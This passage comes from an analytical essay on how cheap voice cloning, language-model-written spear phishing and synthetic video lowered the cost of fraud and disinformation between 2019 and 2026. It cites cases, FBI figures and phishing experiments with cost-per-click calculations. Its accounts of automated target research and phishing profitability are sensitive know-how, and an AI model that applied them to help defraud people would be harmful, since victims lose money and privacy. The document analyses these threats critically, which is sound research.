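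Voice cloning still required computing power and many hours of audio, as Adam had said, but the developer now supplied them once for all speakers, so a fraudster no longer had to pay for training each time. Other developers adopted the method. *Fine-grained Preference Optimization Improves Zero-shot Text-to-Speech* (2025) describes it as the typical design for such systems, and Microsoft's researchers claimed "human parity" in the subtitle of *VALL-E 2* (2024).

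### The New Hampshire robocall

The fake Biden call of January 2024 is the best-documented use of a cheap voice clone, because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, obtained the emails and payment records. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Steve Kramer emailed a script to an acquaintance at 8:57 a.m. on January 20. The acquaintance used ElevenLabs software and sent back two versions at 10:13. The order does not name him, but Paul Carpenter, a magician, had told NBC News that he was that person.

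Those 76 minutes are consistent with Carpenter's claim that the work took him under 20, but they don't prove it. The $1 figure is also based only on his account. NBC reporter Alex Seitz-Wald, who watched him demonstrate the method, told the television station KGW that he was "very surprised by how easy this was". The Independent reported Carpenter's fee as $120, but the FCC found two payments from Kramer's father totaling $150.

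The calls went to 9,581 numbers on the Sunday evening, so even at $150, the higher of these sums, the voice cost less than two cents per call. Kramer arranged everything else himself. He wrote the script and put in "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's. He had a list of likely Democratic voters and hired a company to call them. He took the number that would appear on their phones from the public filings of a group campaigning for Biden. Someone without his decades of experience in campaigns probably would not have known how to do all this.

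The price did fall from thousands of pounds to $1 in four and a half years, but the two figures are not quite comparable, because Adam's was for training a model and Carpenter's was for using one. Biden is also among the most recorded people in the world, so the case does not show how well a clone works from a few seconds of audio.

The call told Democrats to save their vote for November, and nobody knows how many stayed at home because of it. Kramer denied that it had suppressed turnout, arguing that Biden had won by a wide margin as a write-in candidate (Fortune, 2024). The margin shows that the call didn't change the result, but not whether it kept individual voters at home.

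The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for using a false caller ID. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. Connecticut Public's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reported that a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of 11 counts of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate. He had told the jurors that he meant the calls as a warning about AI. The prospect of a $6 million fine adds far more to the cost of an attack than the voice does, at least for an attacker whom the authorities can identify and make pay.

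### Prices in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, a year after the robocall, paid voice-cloning apps cost as little as $5 to $10 a month, and many others were free. Oli Buckley, a professor of cyber security at Loughborough University, gave these figures in *How to guard against voice cloning and deepfake scams* (2025), published by the English accountants' institute ICAEW. Each app needed a minute of audio for a convincing result. By March 2026 a few seconds from a podcast or a TikTok video were enough, according to *All you need to know about voice spoofing and audio deepfakes* by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, which gave no price.

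A criminal who clones 20 voices a month on a $10 subscription pays 50 cents per voice. If one call in ten succeeds, as assumed earlier, each success has to bring in only $5 to cover the cloning, which by then costs less than the caller's own time.

Software was also beginning to make live voice impersonation easier. A robocall needs only a recording, but a con usually involves conversation, and typing out each reply for a program to read aloud takes too long. In 2021 the start-up Respeecher had a tool that converted a person's speech directly into another voice, but the company did not let clients operate it themselves. In a talk that ICAEW reported, Buckley chatted freely with an imitation of the actor Michael Gambon as Dumbledore. He said this would have been impossible six months earlier.

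### Company frauds

The earliest well-known case dates from March 2019, before the BBC article. The head of a British energy company took a call from someone he believed to be his boss at the German parent company, who asked him to send €220,000 to Hungary within the hour. The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO’s Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019) relied on the account of Euler Hermes, the company's insurer. The money went from Hungary to Mexico and then elsewhere, and the insurer covered the loss.

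Kragh told Tech Monitor that the victim had recognised his superior's slight German accent and was "very sure that it was the same voice". She suspected that criminals had used cloning against other clients, but this was the only case the insurer could prove. But Tech Monitor also reported that investigators had captured only one criminal audio deepfake, a voicemail that a client of the security company Nisos received in 2020. The energy case therefore seems to rest on the victim's memory and the circumstances of the call, and a good human mimic could have left the same evidence.

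The $35 million bank theft is famous but thinly documented. Authorities in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) said that on 15 January 2020 a caller used a clone of a company director's voice to persuade a branch manager to make a series of transfers for an acquisition. Emails that appeared to come from the director and a lawyer supported the request. The case became public in 2021, when Forbes found a UAE request for American help in court papers. According to a copy of the Forbes report on cur.at, the UAE sought help with $400,000 that had reached US accounts. Commsrisk's *Cloned Voice of Company Director Used for $35mn Bank Theft* attributes the claim that the voice was cloned to UAE police.

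Accounts differ even on where the manager worked. ICAEW places him at a UAE bank. *Deep Voice Facilitated $35 Million Bank Heist in 2020* (2021) describes a theft from a UAE bank, but the AI Incident Database files it under a heading about a Hong Kong manager and a "purported" fraud. *Dubai Police arrest gang accused of using AI to steal $36m* (Al Shouk, November 2023) reported the arrest of 43 people over thefts from two Asian companies. The similar sum and the emails to branch managers suggest this was the same case, but nobody appears to have confirmed it.

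Smaller cases followed. Alsever described a pharmaceutical company whose finance chief sent $200,000 in February 2021 after receiving a voicemail in his chief executive's voice and an email from the executive's account. He discovered the fraud ten days later, when the caller asked for another $200,000 while the real chief executive was in the office. Eric Cole, a security consultant, told Alsever he had worked with 17 companies that lost an average of $175,000 to scams using cloned voices. Alsever didn't report how Cole knew the voices were clones.

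With these sums at stake, the voice was affordable even at Adam's price, so the later fall in price can't have made much difference to whether such frauds were profitable. Cheaper cloning could have led to more of them by removing the need for a talented mimic. Tech Monitor gave that need as the reason phone frauds were only about 1% of phishing scams.

### The official figures

The latest official US loss figures are for 2025. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion that people reported losing to internet crime that year. Older adults accounted for $352 million of the AI-related losses, according to AARP, the organisation for older Americans. *AI is making financial scams harder to spot* (Huffman, 2026) still used the 2025 complaint count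 in December 2026.

Very little of the $893 million is clearly about cloned voices:

| Type of fraud, 2025 | Reported losses involving AI | How AI comes in, according to the FBI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investment | $632 million | Generated conversations, fake videos and voices of celebrities |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | Generated emails, sometimes a cloned voice |
| Romance and confidence | $19 million | Fake profiles and scripts, cloned voices of relatives |
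| "Distress" calls alone | over $5 million | Cloned voices of relatives |

The FBI uses the term "business email compromise" for frauds in which someone poses as an executive or supplier to get a company to send money, including cases like those at the energy and pharmaceutical companies. The $30 million came from only 135 complaints and was about 1% of the $3 billion businesses lost to such frauds. The FBI's figures do not separate calls from emails.

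The figures could be too low or too high. The FBI believes that many victims of investment scams don't realise AI was involved, and many people never report fraud. But a complaint counts as AI-related if the victim mentioned AI, and a victim who has read about voice cloning may blame it for an ordinary impersonation. There is also no trend to examine, because the FBI's comparison tables for older victims show no AI figures for 2023 or 2024.

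### Whether the voice was a clone

The same doubt affects almost every story about a relative's cloned voice. Gary Schildhorn, a lawyer, took a call from someone who sounded like his son Brett, weeping and saying that he had hit a pregnant woman with his car and was in custody. Within minutes, someone posing as a public defender called and asked for $15,000 for bail. Schildhorn told his daughter-in-law, word reached the real Brett, and Brett called his father before Schildhorn paid anything.

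Schildhorn told Tech Monitor that he didn't know whether he had heard a deepfake or a skilled impersonator. He later heard from victims of nearly identical calls and took the similarity as a sign that criminals had a tool they could use at scale. A script would explain the similarity just as well. The "son" only had to cry for a moment before a stranger took over, and people who are crying don't sound much like themselves.

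Criminals were running this scam, often called the grandparent scam, well before they could clone voices. Showing that cloning added to the harm would require field data on how much more often people pay when the voice is a copy of their relative's, and no such data seem to exist. Surveys are not a substitute, because they record what people believe about the calls they receive. ICAEW cites research by Starling Bank in which 28% of UK adults thought that a voice-cloning scam had targeted them in the year to August 2024.

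A recording can sometimes show whether a voice was cloned. Nisos compared its client's voicemail with a person speaking the same words, and found that the voicemail had unnatural changes in pitch and no background noise. But victims rarely record calls, so there is usually nothing to test by the time they suspect fraud. News reports still describe the voices as clones, as *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) did in October 2026.

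If the FBI's figure for distress calls is even roughly right, losses of $5 million are small for a method anyone can use for free, though underreporting could hide a much larger sum. Imitating a voice may never have been the main obstacle, since the caller still has to find out who someone's relatives are, keep a frightened person on the line and collect the money before anyone checks. However good the clone is, a family can defeat the call by agreeing on a safe word, as the voice expert in Arshad's article recommends, or by ringing the relative back.

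## 2023 to 2026: language models take over the labour of personalised phishing

Voice cloning saves a fraudster some work, but he still has to find out whom to call and what story that person would believe. Spear phishing takes the same kind of research, plus a new message for each target.

This labour kept the attack rare because, as Herley explained, only unusually valuable targets were worth the effort. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, by Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, cites an estimate by the email security company Barracuda Networks that spear phishing makes up 0.1% of phishing emails but is linked to 66% of data breaches. If that is even roughly right, cheaper personalisation could matter a great deal.

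### Warnings from 2016 and 2018

*Weaponizing data science for social engineering* (Seymour and Tully, 2016) presented a program that wrote phishing tweets for individual Twitter users, with harmless links. Their 2018 paper, *Generative Models for Spear Phishing Posts on Social Media*, describes a two-hour contest between the program and a human using ready-made messages. The program reached 819 people and got up to 275 clicks (34%), while the human reached 129 people and got up to 49 clicks (38%). The program was no more persuasive than the human, but it was six times as fast.

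They chose Twitter partly because its users tolerate broken English, which programs still produced at the time. According to Computerworld, the two took about two months to write the tool.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a widely cited forecast, described spear phishing as "relatively expensive" and impossible to carry out en masse. It treated both limits as temporary but gave no date for when they would end. If software could do some of the research and writing, more people would be able to mount such attacks, and they could be less selective about their targets. They might not need to speak the target's language.

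### "They don't need them"

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By April 2023 the seller of a spam program used by criminals was advertising ChatGPT as a built-in drafting aid, according to Trend Micro's *Hype vs. Reality*. Some security professionals still doubted that ChatGPT would make much difference.

In May 2024, Chris Novak, a senior director of cybersecurity consulting at Verizon, said hackers weren't using language models because "they don't need them". He agreed that the models could help criminals deceive people in many languages, but said that simple phishing already worked and that hackers would not choose a more complex method "unless they had to". He described AI as "not a threat – at least, not yet", and thought hackers would probably turn to it if easier methods stopped working.

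In Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report*, Hylender, Langlois and colleagues (2024) also questioned whether AI assistance would "really move the needle on successful attacks". They had searched criminal forums and found barely 100 mentions of generative AI alongside terms such as "phishing" or "malware" in two years, according to Channel Futures' *Verizon DBIR*. They did not think a breakthrough was imminent, except in deepfakes. Robert Hughes, RSA's security chief, said in README's *AI-powered phishing* that the risks were "similar to what we face already".

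This is the argument that cheaper methods do the same job, applied to effort instead of money. It is a good argument about generic phishing, because someone who sends one text to a million people saves almost no effort by having a machine write it. But spear phishing by hand is laborious, so a criminal who wanted to minimise effort would want to automate it.

Verizon's 2024 report also covered only incidents from November 2022 to October 2023, so its data ended less than a year after ChatGPT came out. Some of the evidence for alarm was weak too. The security company Darktrace reported a 135% rise in "novel social engineering attacks" on its customers between January and February 2023 and attributed it to chatbots, but the rise alone doesn't show that chatbots wrote the emails.

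### The price of one message

A year before Novak's article, Julian Hazell of the Oxford Internet Institute described in *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* how he used GPT-3.5 to generate personalised emails for more than 600 British Members of Parliament, at less than a cent each. He never sent them. A sample email from the better GPT-4 cost two cents, and at that price the whole set would have cost about $12. Hazell had no formal background in cybersecurity and completed the main steps in a few hours.

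The models worked from the politicians' Wikipedia pages, so volunteers had already done much of the research that a criminal would have to do on an ordinary person. Hazell's figures are good evidence about the cost of writing the messages but weaker evidence about the cost of a whole attack, and they don't measure whether anyone would have clicked.

Later cost estimates differ mostly because the software does different amounts of work. *SpearBot* (2024) describes a system that revises its drafts repeatedly and costs 13 to 15 cents per email, less than the average American earns in a minute. An email to a student used about 7,590 tokens, at an average price of $20 per million. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) gives a cost of 0.2 to 0.4 cents per email, which covers only generating the text.

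### The experiment with 101 volunteers

*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, a February 2026 journal article by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, tested language models on both researching real recipients and writing phishing emails to them. The article revises the 2024 preprint *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, which gave the cost of an automated email as four cents.

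They recruited 101 people, mainly around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly assigned them to four groups. The control group received an adapted spam email. The second group received an email written by human experts, the third received fully automated emails, and the fourth received automated emails that a person had checked and could change.

| Email | Recipients who clicked | Labour per email in the profit model | Hourly profit above a US wage | Hourly profit above the global average wage |
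| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adapted spam | 12% | 15 minutes | –$33 | –$0.80 |
| Human experts | 54% | 30 minutes | –$31 | $1.20 |
| Fully automated | 54% | 1 minute | $66 | $98 |
| Automated with human help | 56% | 4.4 minutes | $7 | $40 |

Human help added at most two percentage points to click rates and used up most of the profit, whereas a year earlier it had raised click rates much more. In a test with 112 people, *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024) reported click rates of 43% to 81% for emails that combined GPT with rules written by experts. GPT-4 alone had reached at most 44%, according to Czybik and colleagues. Heiding and colleagues judged that 25% of the AI's emails needed no changes in 2023, compared with 71% in 2024.

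The profit columns use the same kind of formula as before, with the attacker's time charged at an hourly wage and five cents added per automated email for computing and delivery. They keep the preprint's $136 payoff and 2.35% conversion rate, which make a click worth about $3.20.

Including the tool's $16,120 cost, the break-even point at the global average wage of $2.25 an hour is 9,878 targets, slightly fewer than in the preprint. It falls to 2,832 if 7.9% of clicks lead to money, and rises to 45,860 if 0.6% do.

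An attacker who has the option of hiring people needs more targets before automation is the better choice. With labour at $2.25 an hour, an expert's email costs about $1.14 and an automated one about $0.09. The saving of $1.05 per target covers the cost of the tool after about 15,400 targets. Heiding and colleagues write that automation is already the better choice at around 5,000, but their own inputs don't seem to support this.

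A bigger problem with the human figures is that the economic model counts half an hour of labour for each recipient, although the experts wrote one email, an invitation to join a research project, and sent it to everyone in their group. If the half hour were counted only once for the 24 recipients, the experts would earn about $48 an hour above a US wage, not far below the $66 for automation. Heiding and colleagues reasonably point out that one email would not suit a larger and more varied audience. But this means automation saves a lot of labour only when the recipients have too little in common to be sent the same message.

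### The field study at a German university

Czybik and colleagues ran a much larger test on the 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig and published the results at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. The test was part of the university's regular phishing training. The university told staff beforehand that an exercise was coming, which probably made them more careful.

The researchers started with only email addresses and found public information about 4,010 people. They sent automated personalised emails to 3,310 of them. A senior security researcher wrote emails by hand to another 100, chosen at random, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each. Most of the other employees received generic emails, half written by a person and half by a language model.

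Generic emails got clicks from 3.9% of recipients, and who wrote them made little difference. Personalised emails got clicks from 10.0% of recipients when they were automated and 24.2% when they were written manually.

Among people with public information online, automated personalisation multiplied the click rate by about 1.8. Czybik and colleagues say it "almost triples" the rate, but they compare personalised emails with all generic ones. Most of the people who got generic emails had no public information online, and such people clicked less. Among people with public information, 5.9% clicked on a generic email and 10.4% on a personalised one. The paper's figure for personalised emails is 10.0% because it is a share of emails sent, while the other rates are shares of emails delivered.

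More information about a target did not make the emails more effective. The third of recipients with the longest profiles clicked only 6.3% of the time, about half the rate of the others. The models tended to paraphrase long profiles and lose specific details, which made the emails less personal. Some recipients with long profiles may also be more careful.

### What a click costs

Czybik and colleagues put the cost of 4,010 automated emails at about $120, of which $100 was for 50 hours on a rented graphics processor and $20 for web searches. That is $0.03 per email. If a human writer earns $15 an hour, seven minutes of work costs $1.75. Dividing each cost by the click rate gives the price of a click:

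| Who writes the emails | Cost per email | Click rate | Cost per click |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human at $15 an hour | $1.75 | 24.2% | $7.23 |
| Human at $2.25 an hour | $0.26 | 24.2% | $1.08 |
| Machine, $120 for 4,010 emails | $0.03 | 10.0% | $0.30 |
| Machine, $150 for 3,310 emails | $0.045 | 10.0% | $0.45 |

The last row uses a higher estimate from the same paper's introduction. All the figures exclude the cost of developing the software.

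If the human writer is paid $15 an hour, a handwritten email costs 58 times as much as an automated one. The cost per click is only 24 times as high, because the human is more persuasive. The human would have to work for about 62 cents an hour to match the automated cost of $0.30 per click.

To address Novak's argument, a stricter test should count only the clicks that personalisation adds, because generic emails cost almost nothing and still get some clicks. Among comparable people, automated personalisation added about 4.5 clicks per 100 emails, so each extra click cost about $0.67. If a click is worth $3.20, as Heiding and colleagues' figures imply, personalisation earns several times what it costs. It stops being profitable if fewer than about 0.5% of clicks lead to a $136 theft, a threshold just below the lowest conversion rate they considered. Emails written manually at $15 an hour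 lose money at their central estimate. If the conversion rate is realistic, then, even criminals already succeeding with generic phishing had a reason to automate personalised phishing.

### Why the studies disagree about human writers

In one study the language model matched the experts, and in the other a human got more than twice as many clicks. I don't think the first result shows that they are equally good. With about 25 people per group, a 54% click rate is 13 or 14 clicks, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 35% to 71%. A formatting error also turned much of the text into a link in 11 of the 24 expert emails. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the other 13.

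The human benchmarks and the models also differed. Heiding and colleagues compared individually tailored AI emails with one shared email, whereas the researcher in Braunschweig tailored every message. Heiding and colleagues used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, among the best models of 2024. Czybik and colleagues used small models that ran on their own hardware, partly to protect the employees' privacy. In a small trial with volunteers, ChatGPT produced better profiles than those models did.

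The American volunteers had also stated their affiliation and field when they signed up, which made it easier for the software to find the right person. The volunteers were expecting marketing emails, while the German staff had been told to watch for phishing. These differences explain some of the gap between 54% and 10%, but not why the human did better in Braunschweig.

The most likely explanation is that a skilled person writing to one recipient at a time still beat small models, and that Heiding and colleagues never tested such a person. Neither study shows how the best models of late 2026 would compare. The two studies report similar costs of three and four cents per email.

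### From clicks to thefts

After a victim clicks, the thief still needs the victim to give something away, such as a password, and the company's other defences to fail. The thief then has to turn the access into money, which a shortage of money mules can delay. Neither experiment measured any of these steps. Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the time it takes to turn a click into revenue, and that their profit estimates are therefore probably too high.

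Filters can stop an email before anyone sees it. The university in Braunschweig exempted the test emails from its spam filter, but the researchers ran 3,949 of them through its commercial security systems, which flagged only one. Language models may do better. In Heiding and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught about 97% of 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of 18 legitimate ones. With so few legitimate emails, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 15%.

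Screening 1,000 emails with newer models costs $3 to $9. If 1% of emails are phishing, the defender pays roughly 34 to 89 cents for each phishing email screened, while the attacker pays five cents to produce and send one. Screening may still save the defender money, because a prevented theft is worth much more than the cost of screening.

Evidence from real campaigns shows that criminals adopted the technology. eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon's 2026 report describes criminals using generative AI to automate research on targets and write phishing content. ASIS International's *Attackers Increasingly Use AI To Target Trust, CrowdStrike Finds* reports that the security company CrowdStrike found AI tools had helped attackers create, organise and scale phishing. Novak had expected hackers to turn to AI once the easier routes closed. But according to the email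 security company Mimecast, email was still the main route for social engineering, which means tricking people into helping an attacker. Criminals adopted AI while simple phishing was still available, which makes sense if AI had become the easier route.

Verizon's researchers had asked whether it made a real difference, and that is much less clear. According to Mimecast, social engineering figured in 16% of the breaches in the 2026 report. Human error or manipulation of some kind played a part in 62%, compared with 60% a year earlier and the 68% that Novak cited in 2024. These figures show no surge, but they are shares of all breaches, so they can stay flat while the number of phishing attacks grows. Attacks on software flaws did grow in importance. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reported that 31% of breaches began with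 a software flaw, which overtook stolen credentials for the first time in 19 years.

The same release said that fake texts and voice calls succeeded 40% more often than email phishing. IBM studied 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026. It found voice and text-message phishing in 17% of attacks, at an average cost of $5.29 million, according to ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*. These figures don't separate AI-written messages from others, or personalised messages from generic ones.

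Breach statistics also cover organisations, many of which were already worth a human attacker's time. Automating personalisation should make the most difference to people who were previously not worth half an hour of an attacker's time. Their losses are more likely to appear in complaints to the FBI, which are open to the same doubts here as with cloned voices.

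## 2023 to 2026: synthetic video becomes cheap, with uneven effects

Fake video became cheap later than fake text or fake voices. By December 2023 a personalised phishing email cost pennies, but Peter Carlyon, an analyst at RAND Europe, still argued that propagandists would often find a convincing fake video too much trouble. He was responding to a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, that deepfakes threatened democracy. Carlyon pointed out that in the war between Israel and Hamas, people were mostly spreading memes and real clips taken out of context. One influential video added false captions to 2020 footage of Kim Jong-un speaking, so that he appeared to blame Joe Biden for the war.

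Carlyon illustrated the cost with the "deepfake Tom Cruise", a series of TikTok videos from early 2021 in which the actor seemed to practise his golf swing and perform magic tricks.

### What the Tom Cruise videos took

Chris Ume, a Belgian visual-effects artist, made the Tom Cruise deepfakes with Miles Fisher, a Cruise impersonator. Training the model took two months, many hours of Cruise footage and two professional graphics cards, which Helmus priced at $5,795 or more each. Ume then spent 24 hours editing each one-minute video, Sonnemaker reported in *The Tom Cruise deepfakes were hard to create* (2021).

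At $30 an hour, about the average US wage in 2021, 24 hours of editing costs $720. If the two cards produce ten minutes of video in total, they add at least $1,159 per minute. The total is about $1,900 per minute, excluding Fisher's fee and Ume's work during the two months of training.

Helmus thought the delay was itself a limit. A propagandist who needs months to make a video can't use it to exploit this week's news, and events may make it useless before it is ready.

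Carlyon's account of the cost was roughly right for the best deepfakes at the time. Eight months earlier, Intel 471's *Deepfakes and AI* (2023) had examined samples from criminal sellers and found signs of fakery in every one. The security company thought sellers were still some way from offering a truly convincing deepfake at a commercially viable price.

However, Helmus had called these limits "relatively time-bound" in 2022 and expected that people would one day be able to make highly realistic deepfakes with a phone app. Carlyon repeated the cost but left out this forecast, although he accepted that deepfakes might come to have a greater effect on disinformation.

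He also gave reasons that would still hold if the price fell. In a study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, participants rated a convincing video of Vladimir Putin 70% likely to be fake, while the leading detection model rated it 8% likely. People could consider whether Putin would behave that way. Some viewers also don't mind if an image is fake. Millions looked at a crude artificial picture of football fans in Madrid waving a giant Palestinian flag, and Carlyon attributed its reach to its message.

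### One model for every face

In February 2024, two months after the commentary, OpenAI presented Sora, a model that generates videos of up to a minute from a written description. Developers train such a model once, on a very large collection of videos. To make a clip, the model starts from random noise and removes a little at each step, guided by the description, until the frames show the scene. Many such models also accept a photograph as a guide, so one picture of a person can replace the thousands that a face-swap program needed for training.

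The older method requires separate training for each new face. Faking 100 people to the same standard on Ume's two graphics cards would take 200 months, or nearly 17 years. A general model removes this per-person training, as VALL-E did for voices. The user doesn't need an impersonator either, because the model also generates the movements.

By October 2025, just after OpenAI released Sora 2, fake video could cost as little as a few dollars per minute, according to Surfshark's *AI drives deepfake losses to $1.56 billion* (2025). That is a several hundredfold drop from $1,900, but it overstates how much the price fell for videos of the same quality and difficulty. A cheap clip of an invented person is much easier to make than a flawless deepfake of Tom Cruise, and users often pay for several attempts before they get a usable clip.

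The skill required also fell. Trend Micro's *AI Generated Media Drives Real World Fraud, Identity Theft, and Business Compromise* (2025) described criminals trading tutorials and ready-made face-swap tools, and called the barrier to entry "now minimal". The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) was more cautious. Its analysis of 17 face-swap tools found that many were still imperfect, but a few could already impersonate someone convincingly in real time.

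### What criminals charge

The most commonly quoted price for a deepfake comes from the security company Kaspersky, which studied darknet marketplaces and forums. In May 2023, its *A spike in demand* estimated that a minute of deepfake video cost between $300 and $20,000, depending on complexity and quality. Surfshark, which sells privacy software, later repeated the range, credited it to another website, and described it as what a video used to cost to produce. Kaspersky was estimating what criminals charged, which includes the seller's profit. A buyer who could run free software such as DeepFaceLab might have paid much less.

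Other prices come from Group-IB, which also investigates cybercrime, and from a Recorded Future report that Biometric Update's *Dark news from dark web deepfakers are getting their act together* summarised in 2021:

| Date | Offer | Price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 2020 | A criminal buyer's bid for video and photo editing | $16,000 |
| May 2023 | Made-to-order video, per minute | $300 to $20,000 |
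| September 2025 | Real-time fake video, starting price | $50 |
| January 2026 | Deepfake images | $10 to $50 |
| January 2026 | Face-swap software for rent | $1,000 to $10,000 |

Kaspersky (2025) based its claim that deepfake services had become 400 times cheaper on the $50 offer. The claim compares the most expensive video of 2023, at $20,000, with the cheapest of 2025, at $50. The lowest price fell only sixfold, from $300 to $50, and even that is uncertain because the two advertisements offered different services. Kaspersky also thought that many of the 2025 advertisements were probably scams aimed at buyers.

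The rental prices suggest that good real-time software was still expensive. According to Biometric Update's *Deepfake-as-a-service revolutionizing biometrics spoofing and identity fraud*, companies such as Haotian AI rent it to criminals who want to work at scale. Rapid7 (2026) found that some criminal AI services were useful, while others were repackaged public models sold at inflated prices. Criminal price lists are therefore weak evidence of production cost, though they show that sellers expected to find buyers.

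Interest in these services is growing. The security company NordStellar counted 924 dark-web posts about deepfake services in the first five months of 2026, compared with 663 in all of 2025, according to Compare the Cloud's *Dark web deepfake-as-a-service posts up 39% in five months*. The headline's 39% compares five months with a full year; the monthly rate more than tripled, from about 55 posts to 185. The count doesn't measure how many posts led to sales or fraud.

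### Fraud by video call

Criminals were trying fake video calls before Carlyon wrote. The Washington Times (2023) reported that in May 2023 someone used a fake voice and image to pose as a company's chief executive on a WhatsApp call. Another impostor blamed a bad video connection, switched to text messages and asked an employee for money, but didn't get it. In *Threat Actors are Interested in Generative AI, but Use Remains Limited*, Cantos, Riddell and Revelli (2023) of Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, also noted manipulated video in frauds against businesses.

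In January 2024, a month after the RAND commentary, an employee in Hong Kong sent fraudsters $25 million in 15 transfers after a video call with deepfakes. prog.world's *Deepvoice = Deep Trouble* gives these figures but few other details. At $20,000 a minute, the top of Kaspersky's range, an hour of fake video would have cost $1.2 million, or about 5% of the proceeds. So production cost alone can't explain why criminals hadn't carried out many such frauds earlier. A more likely obstacle was that fraudsters can't check video frame by frame for faults during a live call, whereas the makers of the Cruise videos checked their finished footage this way.

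Hackers working for states also use deepfake video. TechRadar's *North Korean hackers use AI-generated video to deliver malware* describes a group that targets cryptocurrency firms. The group contacts people from hijacked Telegram accounts, invites them to fake Zoom calls with deepfake video, and tricks them into installing malware. The operation also needs stolen accounts and half a dozen malicious programs, so cheaper video reduces its total cost only slightly.

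### Cheap video in other frauds

Most of the money lost to deepfakes went to investment scams, which don't need a live conversation. Unit 42's *Dynamics of deepfake scams* shows a typical one, in which a fake Elon Musk promotes an investment scheme called Quantum AI. Its website promised to turn $250 into $9,000. If each victim pays in $250, two victims cover a $300 video, and 80 cover a $20,000 one. A single clip can reach thousands of people, so these scams could have been profitable at 2023 prices. Cheaper video mainly makes it easier to replace a clip after a platform removes it.

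Production cost matters more when a fraudster needs a new fake for every victim. Surfshark describes scammers who generate a picture of a missing pet, tell the owner they have found it and ask for as little as $50. If one owner in ten pays $50, each attempt must cost less than $5 to be profitable. Half an hour of manual photo editing at $30 an hour would cost $15. Image generators brought the cost below $5, which makes this one of the clearest cases of a harm that high costs had been preventing.

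Identity checks are probably a similar case. Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges ask new customers to show their face on camera, so a fraudster who wants many accounts needs many faces. When Intel 471 first looked at the underground market in 2021, one seller claimed to get past the video checks of five cryptocurrency exchanges, but Intel 471 saw little sign that deepfakes were helping criminals in practice. By January 2026, a ready-made synthetic identity sold for up to $15, according to Biometric Update.

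Entirely synthetic faces made up 42.3% of the deepfake identity fraud that the identity-verification company Shufti recorded in 2025, according to ASIS International's *Deepfake identity fraud*. Manipulated live video made up 28.1%, face swaps 17.6%, and fake documents the rest. These shares don't show how many attempts succeeded.

Surfshark estimated total losses from deepfakes at $130 million for 2019 to 2023, nearly $400 million for 2024 and over $1 billion for 2025 up to September. It named falling production costs as a main reason for the rise. But its count includes voices and still images as well as video, and it relies on media reports that state a loss. Journalists were paying more attention to deepfakes by 2025, so part of the increase may come from better coverage. Investment scams accounted for $900 million, or 57% of the total, and the cost of making a clip was never much of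 an obstacle to those.

Some evidence suggests that AI makes scams more profitable. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis estimated that cryptocurrency scams took $17 billion in 2025, and that scams using AI earned 4.5 times as much as others, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's new image model*. The second figure doesn't show that AI caused the difference, because large, well-organised gangs may be more likely to buy AI tools. It also covers every use of AI, not just video.

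### Sexual imagery without consent

Carlyon's argument was about disinformation, and it would have been badly wrong about sexual deepfakes. Sensity had detected about 85,000 deepfake videos online by January 2021, according to Recorded Future (2021). Between 90% and 95% were pornographic, and about 90% of those showed women, probably without their consent. The total was nearly six times Deeptrace's 2019 count, so the number had doubled roughly every six months, not every two months as Recorded Future reported.

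Fake still images had become cheap even sooner. One network on the messaging app Telegram had targeted at least 104,852 women by the time Sensity finished its study. Users uploaded a photograph and an automated program returned a fake nude, so they needed no skill or graphics card. Sonnemaker reported that the victims included children.

Making a deepfake video once required a large collection of footage, which gave private individuals some protection. Celebrities and politicians appear in thousands of pictures, but as late as April 2023 Intel 471 thought it would be difficult to make a convincing deepfake of anyone with few images online. Models that work from a single photograph remove that protection, so a jealous classmate or former partner can now make a deepfake of a private individual. Sensity's counts are too old to show how many more people became victims as a result.

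This abuse can also do political damage. Recorded Future (2024) warned that sexual deepfakes disproportionately target women in politics and the media, and may deter women from running for office. It noted that deepfake pornography had led a male candidate to withdraw from Türkiye's 2023 elections. Such images can humiliate a candidate even if everyone knows they are fake, so an assessment that considers only whether political deepfakes deceive voters would miss this harm.

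### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

Propagandists started using synthetic video once it was cheap. In 2021 a campaign linked to Belarus posted film clips with politicians' faces swapped in, and at least one carried the watermark of Reface, a consumer app. A pro-China campaign known as Dragonbridge used AI-generated news presenters, probably made with commercial services that anyone could use. But when Dragonbridge posted AI-generated images of American leaders in March 2023, Cantos and colleagues saw no significant engagement with them.

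The 2024 elections were a larger test. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 cases in *Wired* magazine's database of AI use in elections around the world. In 39 cases, nobody had meant to deceive. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. Another four cases were financial scams, which leaves 35 cases of political deception.

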